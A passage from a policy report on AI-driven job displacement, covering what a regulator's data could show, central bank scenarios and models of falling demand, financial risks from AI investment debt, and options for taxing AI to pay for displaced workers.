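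The uncertainty is a good reason to avoid large permanent payments to named occupations. It is a weaker reason to avoid rules that pay only when people lose their jobs, because these cost little if the predicted job losses don't happen. If a state waits for mass layoffs before replacing the computers that process benefits, people will wait longer for their money. Anthropic, which develops AI and is better placed than most to predict its progress, limited its June 2026 policy proposals to the effects of AI that already exists or will arrive within about a year, because it could not forecast further ahead. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment looked for policies that make sense to both optimists and pessimists, and recommended better data and trials of wage insurance. A trial would be especially useful for office workers under 50, whom the TAA study did not cover.

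### What the AI regulator can contribute

The regulator would mainly contribute information that the employment ministry cannot get elsewhere. Developers know roughly which industries use their models and for what tasks, and Anthropic already publishes some of this about its own models. The regulator could require every large developer to report this information each quarter in the same format, with customers' names removed. The national statistical office could then match the reports with payroll records and check whether employment falls where AI use grows, as the studies described above tried to do with much weaker measures of use. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* also calls for frequent data on how widely businesses have adopted AI. The figures would miss open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because that use is not reported to developers.

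The regulator may also learn what a new model can do before the public does. If tests show that the model can handle most insurance claims without help, the regulator could warn employment services, which might have months to prepare training and hire staff. Neither kind of report is a normal part of the AI Office's work today. Its powers to demand information exist to enforce the AI Act, so the EU would probably need a new law to collect data on employment.

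Employers should provide information about layoffs. In the United States, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed a bill, which Congress has not passed, that would have large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the totals. As with Challenger's figures, employers would give reasons for layoffs that suited them, but officials could compare the reports with the developers' data. Employers would report more honestly if nobody's benefits depended on what they said.

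The regulator should have no part in individual claims. It does not know why an insurer dismissed a particular clerk. If a million people applied, each of the AI Office's 71 enforcement staff would have about 14,000 claims, which would take nearly eight years at an hour each. Unemployed people need money within weeks. Employment agencies already hold their wage records and pay their benefits, and tribunals hear their appeals.

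If legislators decide to give automatic help to workers in certain occupations, the employment ministry should list those occupations, using the AI regulator's data and figures on vacancies and pay. It should revise the list every year and remove occupations that have recovered. Unions and employers will lobby to add their own occupations, and handling that lobbying would leave the regulator less time to test models.

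## Keeping demand, prices and finance stable

Unemployment benefits and retraining work best while other employers are hiring. If thousands of companies replace staff with AI in the same year, the people who lose pay spend less, and shops and builders that have never used AI may cut jobs too. The government then has to support total spending in the economy as well as individual workers.

Layoffs have not yet taken the United States that far, but companies are spending so much on data centres that they are already pushing up prices. AI has therefore become a problem for central banks before having much effect on unemployment offices.

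### Warsh's three scenarios

Warsh, the Fed chairman, described three scenarios at a conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Warsh Says Super Intelligence Could Transform the US Economy* gives the fullest account. The last column of the table adds the policies that would fit each scenario.

| Scenario | What happens | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | Growth stays above its long-run average, workers and owners both benefit, and almost everyone who wants a job has one | Ordinary interest rate policy |
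| Growth with high unemployment | Output grows faster, but displaced workers have trouble finding other jobs | Benefits, training and perhaps employment subsidies |
| Disappointed investment | AI earns less than investors expected, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises | Lower interest rates, automatic stabilisers and support for lending |

Unemployment rises in the last two scenarios, but they need different policies. Cheaper credit helps when spending has collapsed, but it may mostly raise prices when output is growing and displaced workers lack the skills employers want.

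Warsh calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September telling federal agencies to use that term. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out that elsewhere the word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A reader of Fed speeches could therefore mistake a remark about today's AI for a prediction about much more powerful machines.

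### How automation can reduce demand

Warsh's list leaves out a fourth possibility, that the technology works as hoped but output still falls. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models how this could happen.

Production in the model consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, machines can do some, and progress in AI increases the share that machines can do. If machines do a share *J* of the tasks, their owners receive a share *J* of national income. Workers receive the rest, so the labour share is 1 − *J*.

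Suppose AI raises *J* from 0.40 to 0.45 in an economy that produces 100. Before output changes, workers' income falls from 60 to 55 and owners' income rises from 40 to 45. If workers spend everything they earn and owners spend a fifth of their extra 5, total spending falls by 4.

Firms that sell 4 less produce 4 less, so they pay out less in wages and profits, and spending falls again.

| | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
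|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Income shifts to owners | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| Firms cut output to match sales | 96 | 52.8 | 43.2 |
| Second round of cuts | 93.4 | 51.4 | 42.0 |
| Final position | 88.9 | 48.9 | 40.0 |

When owners' income rises to 45, they want to save more than before, but firms in this example don't want to invest more, so the extra saving only reduces sales. Output falls until owners' income is back at 40. If owners spent half of any extra income instead of a fifth, the first fall in spending would be smaller and the later ones larger, but output would still end at 88.9. Fornaro and Wolf show that, as long as the central bank holds the interest rate after inflation fixed, output always falls to the old automated share divided by the new one, here 0.40/0.45.

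Workers lose more than 18 per cent of their income and the owners as a group gain nothing, even though each firm had a good reason to automate. The insurer in Lyon saves money by replacing its clerk and does not notice that a furniture shop across town has lost a customer. Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity.

In their example, the automated share rises gradually from 0.40 to 0.43, and AI could eventually raise output by 10 per cent. The outcome depends on the central bank.

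| | Before AI | Central bank keeps full employment | Central bank holds the real interest rate fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 | 93 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 62.7 | 53 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 47.3 | 40 |

These are long-run figures. Even with full employment, workers are worse off at first, because their share of income falls before firms have built the machines that raise output. In the model's slump, employment is about 13 per cent below full employment, while people who keep their jobs earn slightly more than before.

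Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, and they call their numbers highly speculative. They cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu in which AI raises owners' share of income by only 0.3 percentage points. With that figure, their formula gives a fall in output of about 0.7 per cent, which a central bank could probably offset without much trouble.

### Two limits on central banks

A central bank can fight the slump by cutting interest rates, which encourages owners to spend and firms to invest. Fornaro and Wolf find that the first limit on this policy is inflation. When machines take over tasks, firms will employ as many people as before only if labour becomes cheaper. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so labour becomes cheaper mainly when prices rise faster than wages.

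In the example with a labour share of 55 per cent, prices would have to rise by about 9 per cent if wages stayed the same and AI did not raise output. If AI raised output per worker by 3 per cent, prices would have to rise by about 6 per cent, and if it raised output by 9 per cent, they would not have to rise at all. The most inflationary technology is therefore one that replaces many workers but saves little money, which Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call a "so-so technology".

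In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, inflation rises at first and later settles slightly below target, as firms build more machines and productivity catches up. A central bank that refused to accept the early inflation would have to raise interest rates and let unemployment rise. It could then face fast productivity growth, high inflation and a weak labour market at once.

The second limit is the zero lower bound. Central banks cannot cut rates far below zero, because people can hold cash instead of accepting a loss on their savings. In the simulation, the interest rate that keeps everyone employed rises at first, while firms are investing heavily, and later falls because workers have less to spend. If it falls too far below zero for the central bank to match, a slump still follows.

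Fornaro and Wolf probably overstate how soon this would happen. They start with an interest rate of only 0.5 per cent on bonds and assume that the rate after inflation cannot fall below zero. In practice, a central bank faces a floor on the rate before inflation, so with inflation at 2 per cent it can cut the rate after inflation to minus 2 per cent.

### Subsidising employment

Fornaro and Wolf suggest that the government pay part of employers' wage bills or cut labour taxes, which has the same effect in the model. A subsidy lowers firms' labour costs without lowering workers' incomes, so it acts on both limits.

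With the automated share at 0.45, a subsidy of 8.3 per cent of wages would bring workers' income back to 60. Employers would pay 55 and the government 5, which it would collect from the owners. Workers could spend as much as before, and the lower cost of labour would cancel the 9 per cent rise in prices. Under Tinbergen's principle, two targets would normally need two instruments, but automation lowers demand and raises prices through the same cause, so one instrument can counter both.

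The subsidy would cost 5 per cent of output, or $1.5 trillion a year in an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one. That is more than 20 times the highest estimate given earlier for supporting displaced workers directly. Most of the money would go to employers for jobs that would have existed anyway. For the much smaller shift that Acemoglu expects, the same method would cost about $90 billion.

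The subsidy reduces investment if everyone already has a job, because it raises workers' spending and the central bank has to raise interest rates. In a slump, it encourages investment because firms expect to sell more. Fornaro and Wolf also assume that the subsidy is too small to affect which tasks firms automate. A very large one could lead firms to employ people for work that machines do more cheaply.

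A subsidy helps the Lyon clerk only if another employer hires her, so it could not replace her unemployment benefit. It might shorten the time she needs the benefit.

### What the model assumes

The result depends most on the assumption that workers spend all their income. In the model, workers own nothing, while the richest 10 per cent own everything, earn no wages and value wealth for its own sake. Many real workers have savings or a pension fund that holds shares in AI companies. AI may also replace well-paid programmers, who save part of their salaries, so spending would fall less than if AI replaced clerks.

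The model economy does not trade with other countries. In practice, if French workers spent less, German carmakers and Italian clothing firms would bear some of the loss. France's own slump would therefore be smaller, but a French subsidy would also help foreign producers. Firms in the model always find it profitable to automate everything they can, and no new occupations appear. Everyone in the model also knows in advance how quickly automation will spread, which nobody does in reality.

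Fornaro and Wolf acknowledge that AI could raise demand if it speeds up scientific discovery as well as automating work. People may then expect higher incomes for years to come, and firms and owners may spend more today.

Other economists have reached different conclusions by changing these assumptions. In a 2024 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, Iñaki Aldasoro and three colleagues found that AI's effect on inflation depends on whether households and firms foresee its gains. If they do, they spend more before the gains arrive, and inflation rises at once. If the gains surprise them, inflation falls at first. Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo found that automation can increase the return on wealth while wages stagnate. That suggests borrowing could become more expensive for firms over time, whereas Fornaro and Wolf expect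 the interest rate to fall once the investment boom ends.

Fornaro and Wolf cite some evidence for this point. Sophia Cho and John Williams of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the labour share and the interest rate consistent with full employment tend to move together. This correlation comes from a period before frontier AI and does not prove that the falling labour share caused the lower rate, but it makes a weak recovery after the data-centre boom more plausible.

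### AI investment is already raising prices

For now, spending in the United States is too high. Prices rose 3.7 per cent in the year to September 2026, and the Fed raised its interest rate that month for the first time since 2023, according to The Pulse of NH's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI ‘shock’ for economy*. Fed Chair Kevin Warsh told an International Monetary Fund (IMF) conference in Bangkok in October that AI spending was raising demand before it raised supply. The war in Iran had also raised oil prices, so AI was only one cause of the inflation.

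Data centres need chips, electricity and copper, which other industries also use. Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation* reports that Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, singled out memory and logic chips in his speech on 13 November. Phone and computer makers have to compete with AI companies for the same memory. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, according to an Associated Press report carried by WOKV.

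Jefferson expects the pressure to ease once chipmakers build more factories and AI makes other businesses more productive. His colleague Lisa Cook is less sure. CNA's *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* reported that she named AI's effect on inflation as a top risk for 2027 and worried about when the productivity gains would come. In mid-November the Fed's rate stood at 3.75 to 4 per cent, and CNA's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* reported that investors and analysts expected another rise at its meeting on 8 and 9 December.

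Higher interest rates may do little to slow investment in AI. In February, Cook (2026) observed in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* that AI investment was soaring even though rates were high by the standards of the previous 20 years. A company that expects enormous profits from AI will pay an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest, but a family may put off buying a house. A laid-off American office worker could then find fewer openings in construction or furniture sales because the Fed was trying to offset spending on data centres.

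The AI Office and California's attorney general have no power to relieve the pressure by slowing the construction of data centres. Planning authorities and electricity regulators can limit construction, but they do so for local reasons and cannot judge how much investment the whole economy can bear.

### What interest rates can do for displaced workers

In her February speech, Cook warned that a rise in unemployment during a productivity boom may not mean that the economy has room to grow without inflation. Cutting interest rates might therefore fail to help people who lose their jobs to AI unless the Fed accepts higher prices. She thought that education, workforce and other policies might help them more directly.

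Suppose AI displaces two million American office workers, raising unemployment from 4.1 to about 5.4 per cent. The Fed cuts interest rates and builders start more houses, but they need electricians, and a claims clerk cannot become one in six months. Builders compete for the electricians available, which raises electricians' wages and house prices. The rate cut still helps a little, because spending picks up and some clerks find work in shops and restaurants. Training clerks as electricians would reduce both unemployment and inflation, but much more slowly.

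In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, by contrast, the unemployed could do the jobs that firms would offer if sales were higher. A legislator cannot use the unemployment rate alone to tell which case applies. Falling sales and few vacancies in every industry would point to weak demand. If employers outside the affected occupations could not fill their vacancies, displaced workers would more likely need new skills.

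Michael Barr (2026), also a Fed governor, agrees in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that monetary policy cannot cure lasting changes in the kinds of workers that employers need. He adds that policymakers may not be able to tell these changes from an ordinary downturn as they happen, and that the changes may affect only some parts of the labour market. He expects the disruption to be painful but fairly short, and thinks other branches of government would have to act if it lasted.

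IMF staff came to a similar view in 2024, when they recommended stronger unemployment insurance to cushion job losses from AI. Benefits also support demand, and officials can pay them without first deciding whether the job losses are temporary.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has less freedom to help the Lyon clerk than the Fed would have. American law requires the Fed to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices. The EU treaties make stable prices the ECB's main goal and let it support other goals only if doing so does not endanger price stability. The ECB also sets one interest rate for 21 countries. If AI eliminated office jobs in France while German employers were short of workers, the ECB would have to set a rate for average conditions across the euro area. France could spend more, within the EU's limits on government debt, but the EU could help on a large scale only by borrowing.

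The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the Fed to stop forecasting the effects of AI and follow a fixed rule that ties interest rates to inflation and unemployment. If AI makes the economy more productive, the gains will appear in the data and the rate set by the rule will change accordingly. This would keep the Fed from acting on an optimistic guess about productivity, which is a real risk when estimates vary so widely.

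But a rule also depends on estimates. The best-known rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, sets the interest rate by adding 2 per cent for the normal rate after inflation, the inflation rate, half of the amount by which inflation exceeds 2 per cent, and half of the gap between actual and potential output. With inflation at 3.5 per cent and no output gap, it gives 6.25 per cent. If AI had lowered the normal rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent, it would give 4.75 per cent. Jefferson thinks faster productivity growth could raise the normal rate instead. The rule also requires an estimate of potential output, which is hard to make if nobody knows whether displaced workers can do the jobs on offer.

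### AI debt and share prices

If AI disappoints, Barr expects the main danger to move from the labour market to the financial system. He cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years, and notes that other estimates are higher. He points to the American railways of the late nineteenth century and the fibre-optic networks of the early 2000s, where companies built more than their customers needed. The damage to lenders was more limited in the fibre-optic case.

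Debt matters because a borrower has to repay it even if the investment fails. Suppose a company borrows $800 million to build a data centre for $1 billion, finds no customer, and sells the building for $500 million. The owners lose their $200 million and the lenders lose $300 million. If a fifth of the $1 trillion of debt turned out this badly, lenders would lose $75 billion. Thousands of pension funds and insurers could absorb that loss between them, but if it fell on a few lenders that had concentrated on data centres, it might bankrupt them and leave them unable to lend to anyone else.

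Falling share prices affect the economy more slowly. Jefferson noted in November that optimism about AI has raised share prices and that richer households are spending more. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated that Americans spend about 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar of shares they own. If shares lost $10 trillion, households would spend about $300 billion less a year, or 1 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. Companies would also stop building data centres, but part of the lost spending would hit Asian producers because many of the chips come from abroad.

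Central banks are better equipped for this scenario than for the one with growth and high unemployment. Spending and inflation would both be falling, so cutting interest rates would be the right response to both. The Fed would have almost four percentage points to cut. According to the Cato Institute, the economy eventually recovers in the Fed staff's version, but without the productivity gains investors had hoped for.

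Three bodies watch for this kind of danger.

| Body | Who chairs it | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Financial Stability Oversight Council | Treasury secretary | Put a large financial company that isn't a bank under Fed supervision; recommend stricter rules | Cannot do this to a company whose business is mainly AI |
| European Systemic Risk Board | ECB president | Issue warnings and recommendations, which the recipients must follow or explain why not | Cannot give orders |
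| Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee | Governor of the Bank | Make banks hold more capital against losses; limit risky mortgage lending | Has little control over foreign investors |

The Bank of England's committee warned in October 2025 that shares in AI-focused technology companies looked expensive and that the risk of a sharp fall had grown. In January 2026 the IMF warned that lower expectations of AI could reduce investment and cause an abrupt fall in financial markets. Neither could say when a fall might happen. Share prices can look too high for years, and a supervisor that acts on every warning will deprive sound businesses of credit.

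The more useful task is to make sure lenders can survive a bust. Bank supervisors can require more capital for data-centre loans and ask how much a bank has lent to investment funds that finance the same buildings. They have less information about the funds. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council could put a very large fund under the Fed's supervision, but this power covers only financial companies. The law defines these as companies with at least 85 per cent of their revenue or assets in finance. An AI developer with $100 billion of debt would not qualify, even if its failure would harm many lenders.

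### Which AI regulator decisions affect the economy

An AI regulator cannot do any of this work itself, because it cannot set interest rates, lend to a bank that is running out of cash, or spend $1.5 trillion on subsidies. Some of its decisions will still affect the people who have these powers.

Recalling an AI model could destabilise the financial system. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year and owes $50 billion a year to the companies that run its data centres. The AI Office orders it to withdraw its main model, and its annual revenue falls to $40 billion. Even if it paid for nothing else, it would be $10 billion short. The data-centre companies might then miss payments on their own loans, and investors might sell shares in every developer that uses similar methods. If the model could help someone make a pathogen, the regulator should recall it anyway. The central bank would need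 to be ready to lend, and bank supervisors would need to know which banks stood to lose money.

A regulator responsible for share prices or financial stability as well as safety would have a reason to delay that recall. Developers would also have a reason to borrow more, since the regulator would hesitate to act against a company whose failure could damage the banks. Making a different body responsible for financial stability lets the regulator judge the model by its dangers alone.

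Expensive safety tests can affect finance more slowly. If only three developers can afford them, most banks and insurers may end up using the same few models. An error in one model could then cause many of them to make the same bad loans, and withdrawing it would disrupt all its users on the same day. In December 2025 the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers listed reliance on a few similar models as one way AI could spread losses through the financial system. A bank's supervisor, unlike the AI regulator, can find out how much the bank depends on a particular model.

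The timing of approvals matters to the economy if it affects many products at once. Delaying one claims system by three months would not noticeably change the national accounts. Requiring every new frontier model to wait a year would postpone the productivity gains that Jefferson expects to bring inflation down. It would also give displaced workers more time to find other jobs. If companies had borrowed on the assumption that they could sell the models immediately, the delay might cause the disappointment in Warsh's third scenario. The central bank should include such a delay in its forecasts, as it would a new tax.

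## Raising the money, and at which level of government

Supporting a million displaced American workers would cost about $27 billion, and neither the AI regulator nor the central bank can raise that money. A legislature has to find something to tax while job losses are shrinking the revenue from its existing taxes.

### Job losses cut tax revenue too

RAND estimates that about two-thirds of US federal revenue comes from labour, through payroll taxes and the income tax. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, put the share at 84 per cent for 2024, but they count all individual income tax, including tax on dividends and capital gains, so RAND's figure is the better measure of what AI could put at risk. The Congressional Budget Office expects corporate taxes to raise $404 billion in 2026, compared with $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's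 *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

The federal government collects about $14,200 a year from the job of an unmarried American who earns $60,000: $9,180 in payroll taxes, half of it from her employer, and roughly $5,000 in income tax. If an AI model that costs $10,000 a year replaces her, her employer saves about $54,600. If the employer keeps all of that as profit, it owes about $11,500 more in corporate tax. If competitors force it to pass the savings on through lower prices, it owes nothing more, and the government loses the whole $14,200 in the same year that she claims $12,000 in unemployment benefit. The $10,000 goes to an AI developer, and Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profits and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

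Price and Suresh simulate one economy in which AI displaces a tenth of the workforce and another in which it displaces everyone. Losing well-paid office jobs does the most damage to revenue, because those workers pay much of the income tax. Corporate tax rates would have to roughly double for tax on the extra profits to replace the lost tax on wages. If developers sold AI at cost, there might be little extra profit to tax.

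Economists at the Yale Budget Lab are more optimistic, projecting that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3 per cent, to federal revenue in 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). Their scenario also has a falling labour share, but the economy grows fast enough to make up for it. For example, suppose a country taxes income from work at 25 per cent and income from capital at 10 per cent, and the labour share falls from 60 to 55 per cent. Revenue falls from 19 to 18.25 per cent of output, so output has to grow by about 4 per cent to keep revenue where it was. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares the $216 billion with a forecast deficit of $2.2 trillion for the same year, so the extra revenue would cover only about a tenth of the deficit.

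### Who has proposed what

Most of the new proposals came from American politicians in an election year. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives in August. Common Dreams reported that Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran for governor of California, wanted AI companies to pay into a Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund that would guarantee jobs to displaced workers. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, proposed an "AI Dividend" of direct payments to Americans while running for Congress, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies.

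| Proposal | Base and rate | Trigger | Yearly revenue | If AI use moves abroad | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's bill | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI sales, whichever raises more | Starts a year after enactment; rate rises if unemployment passes 5% | $3 billion for each $100 billion of sales | Falls | In committee; lapses in January 2027 |
| Steyer's fund | "A fraction of a cent" per unit of data | None | Unknown without a rate | Falls | Steyer lost the June primary |
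| AI Dividend | AI use, shares in developers, smaller tax breaks; no rates | Falling employment or pay, or productivity growth without new jobs | Unknown without rates | Token tax falls; shares hold up better | Bores lost the June primary |
| Sanders's fund | Half the shares of companies with AI revenue of $200 million or more, once | Enactment | About $350 billion | Shares also earn from foreign sales | Senate bill; lapses in January 2027 |
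| General tax reform | Consumption, profits, capital gains, wealth | None needed | $220 billion to $340 billion from a 5% value-added tax | Consumption tax holds up; profits can move | RAND's options, not a bill |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of its own shares | More shares if its value rises | About $2.5 billion if it pays out 5% a year | Falls if customers change supplier | Announced in October; needs shareholders' approval |

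Neither defeat is much evidence about the plans themselves. Bores lost 39 per cent to 35 in a race that drew more than $27 million from groups on both sides of the AI debate, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. CBS News reports that Steyer came third with about 23 per cent.

### How much could a tax on AI sales raise?

A 10 per cent tax would have to apply to $270 billion of AI sales to cover a $27 billion bill. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined sales running at roughly $30 billion a year. Both have grown very quickly since, so the table covers a wide range and a legislator would need newer figures.

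| Taxable AI sales | Revenue at 3% | Revenue at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $0.9 billion | $3 billion |
| $90 billion | $2.7 billion | $9 billion |
| $270 billion | $8.1 billion | $27 billion |
| $900 billion | $27 billion | $90 billion |

Even if sales had tripled since 2025, a 10 per cent tax would cover only a third of the bill. The tax would also raise prices, so customers would buy less. If sales fell by a tenth, they would have to start at $300 billion for the tax to cover the whole bill. The Cato Institute cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion for 2027, but that figure is for spending on AI, not developers' sales.

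Casar's starting rates would raise much less than a 10 per cent rate would. On $90 billion of sales, they would raise $2.7 billion, enough for about 45,000 jobs at $60,000 each. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, charities and unions to hire people for work such as building houses and caring for children.

Casar uses two measures because a token is a poor unit to tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) note in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that each company defines its own, so the same prompt can produce different counts on different models. Casar explained in an interview quoted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* that the tax on sales would apply instead if developers redefined the token to pay less.

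A fixed tax per token, such as Steyer's "fraction of a cent", could also far exceed the price of the tokens. If a developer charges $10 for a million tokens, a tax of a tenth of a cent on each would come to $1,000, a hundred times the price. Prices also fall quickly, so a charge that looks modest this year could be ruinous next year. A percentage tax avoids both problems, but its revenue falls along with the price.

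Economists also disagree about who should pay. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, prefer token taxes that fall on final users and exempt business purchases, because taxing what firms buy distorts how they produce. But the exemption would cover the insurer that replaced its clerk. The tax would therefore replace lost revenue without discouraging automation, which may be the right choice if legislators care more about revenue than about slowing automation. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes the same tension between these goals, since a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

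Whether companies can avoid the tax by moving business abroad depends on where the government collects it. If only American developers pay, American customers can buy from foreign ones, and critics quoted by The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, call this a subsidy for foreign suppliers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes collecting the tax at the point of sale, so that a foreign company selling to an American would owe the same tax. This would still miss open-weight models, because a company can run one without buying it. Rep. Greg Casar's office says his bill would tax a company that used such a model to cut its workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to decide why a company employs fewer people, the question on which Trade Adjustment Assistance failed.

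### Taking shares in AI companies

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would take payment in stock. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that the fund would pay Americans 5 per cent of its value each year, and that companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest. Wamhoff and colleagues cite an estimate that the fund would start at about $7 trillion, enough for roughly $1,000 a person in the first year. The estimate assumes the shares would keep their value when the government takes half of them, which is doubtful. The $200 million threshold would also cover companies well beyond the frontier developers.

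Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, has reportedly suggested a smaller version, in which leading AI companies would each give the US government a 5 per cent stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value 5 per cent of six companies at about $800 billion. Selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise around $1.4 trillion over ten years if prices rose by 10 per cent a year. They call this inadequate compared with the national debt and the cost of pensions, but an average of $140 billion a year would more than cover the $29 billion to $65 billion a year that displaced workers might need. President Trump has said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

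Shares are a much better way to pay for job losses caused by automation than for those caused by an AI crash. If AI replaces many workers, developers will probably earn more, and the fund will grow as the need for it grows. If AI disappoints investors, the fund will shrink just as unemployment rises. An $800 billion fund that lost 60 per cent of its value would have $320 billion left, and selling shares then would push prices down further.

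A government that owns part of a developer loses money when its own regulator recalls one of the developer's models. Holding non-voting shares in a separately managed fund would reduce the temptation to interfere with the regulator but not remove it, because the treasury would still know how much a recall cost.

### Promises from developers

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise, before they become enormously rich, to give away part of any profits that are very large compared with the world economy. If the threshold were 1 per cent of world output, a company would pay nothing until its annual profit reached about $1.2 trillion, several times what any company earns now. Millions of people could lose their jobs before any company reached that threshold.

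Anthropic's commitment is the closest existing example. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the fund could receive another 2 per cent of the shares for each 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic has yet to announce. Investors valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, so 5 per cent is worth about $50 billion. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the company's value reached $1.5 trillion and the board approved the extra shares, the fund would hold shares worth about $105 billion.

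But the board can decline, and the trigger is Anthropic's success rather than job losses. The fund might make payments to "specific populations", and the company names the labour market as one possible focus. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic has not decided who will benefit. Displaced workers cannot claim against a fund like this, and legislators should not count on it when drawing up a budget.

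### Taxing everyone a little

RAND prefers broad reform that does not depend on defining AI. Its options include a value-added tax (VAT), which buyers pay on almost everything, higher taxes on capital gains and inheritances, and a corporate tax that rises with profits per head. Another option is to lower payroll taxes for employers, which would reduce revenue but make it cheaper to keep workers.

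The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that a 5 per cent VAT would raise between $2.2 trillion and $3.4 trillion over ten years, depending on what it exempted. Raising $27 billion a year would require a VAT of about half a per cent, compared with a 10 per cent levy on a $270 billion AI industry. Moving data centres abroad would not avoid the VAT, because it taxes what people buy, wherever the seller produced it.

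The objection to a consumption tax is that displaced workers would pay it too. Congress could return the money to people on low incomes, but a new tax would be unpopular, and nobody would set up a system to collect half a per cent.

European countries already collect some tax on AI through VAT, though it replaces little of the revenue they lose when AI replaces a worker. Because insurance is exempt from VAT, an insurer generally cannot reclaim the VAT on what it buys. If the Lyon insurer pays €5,000 a year before tax for its model, France collects another €1,000 in VAT. The social contributions on the clerk's €30,000 salary came to well over €10,000 a year.

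### Should the money go into a separate fund?

Casar's bill would earmark all revenue from the tax for the Work Protection Administration, according to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Voters may accept a tax more readily if they know what it pays for, and this one would take the money from an industry that gains from automation. In a budget shortage, workers would not have to compete with hospitals for that money.

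The weakness is that revenue rarely matches need. In a boom, the fund may collect more than it can spend sensibly, as the American vaccine fund does while claimants wait years for a decision. In a bust, AI sales fall and unemployment rises. Casar's rate would go up, but if sales fell by half, it would have to double just to keep revenue steady, and the higher tax would fall on an industry already struggling.

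Earmarking a tax for a programme also does not always increase that programme's budget. If Congress gives training $5 billion from an AI tax and then cuts $5 billion from the existing training budget, workers gain nothing. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests collecting the money first and deciding how to spend it once the effects on jobs are clearer. That avoids paying for the wrong programme, but Congress could spend the savings on whatever it wants most that year.

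Unemployment benefits and wage insurance should draw on general revenue and borrowing, because workers cannot wait for a fund to fill. An AI tax can help cover the cost later. A separate fund makes more sense for injuries, because the developers that pay into it also create the risk.

Bores's triggers would need more precise wording before they could release money. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists them as a sustained fall in labour force participation, squeezed pay in affected industries, and rapid productivity growth without new jobs. Participation also falls as a population ages, so that trigger should count only people of working age, perhaps 25 to 54, and specify how large the fall must be and how long it must last. Otherwise, officials would have to judge for themselves when payments to Americans should start.

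### What a legislature must specify

Congress doesn't have to fix the rate of every charge itself. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered the Universal Service Fund, which helps pay for telephone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural health care. Telephone companies have to contribute. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the percentage they owe by dividing the fund's expected cost by their revenue from interstate and international calls. A private non-profit company runs the fund and prepares the estimates.

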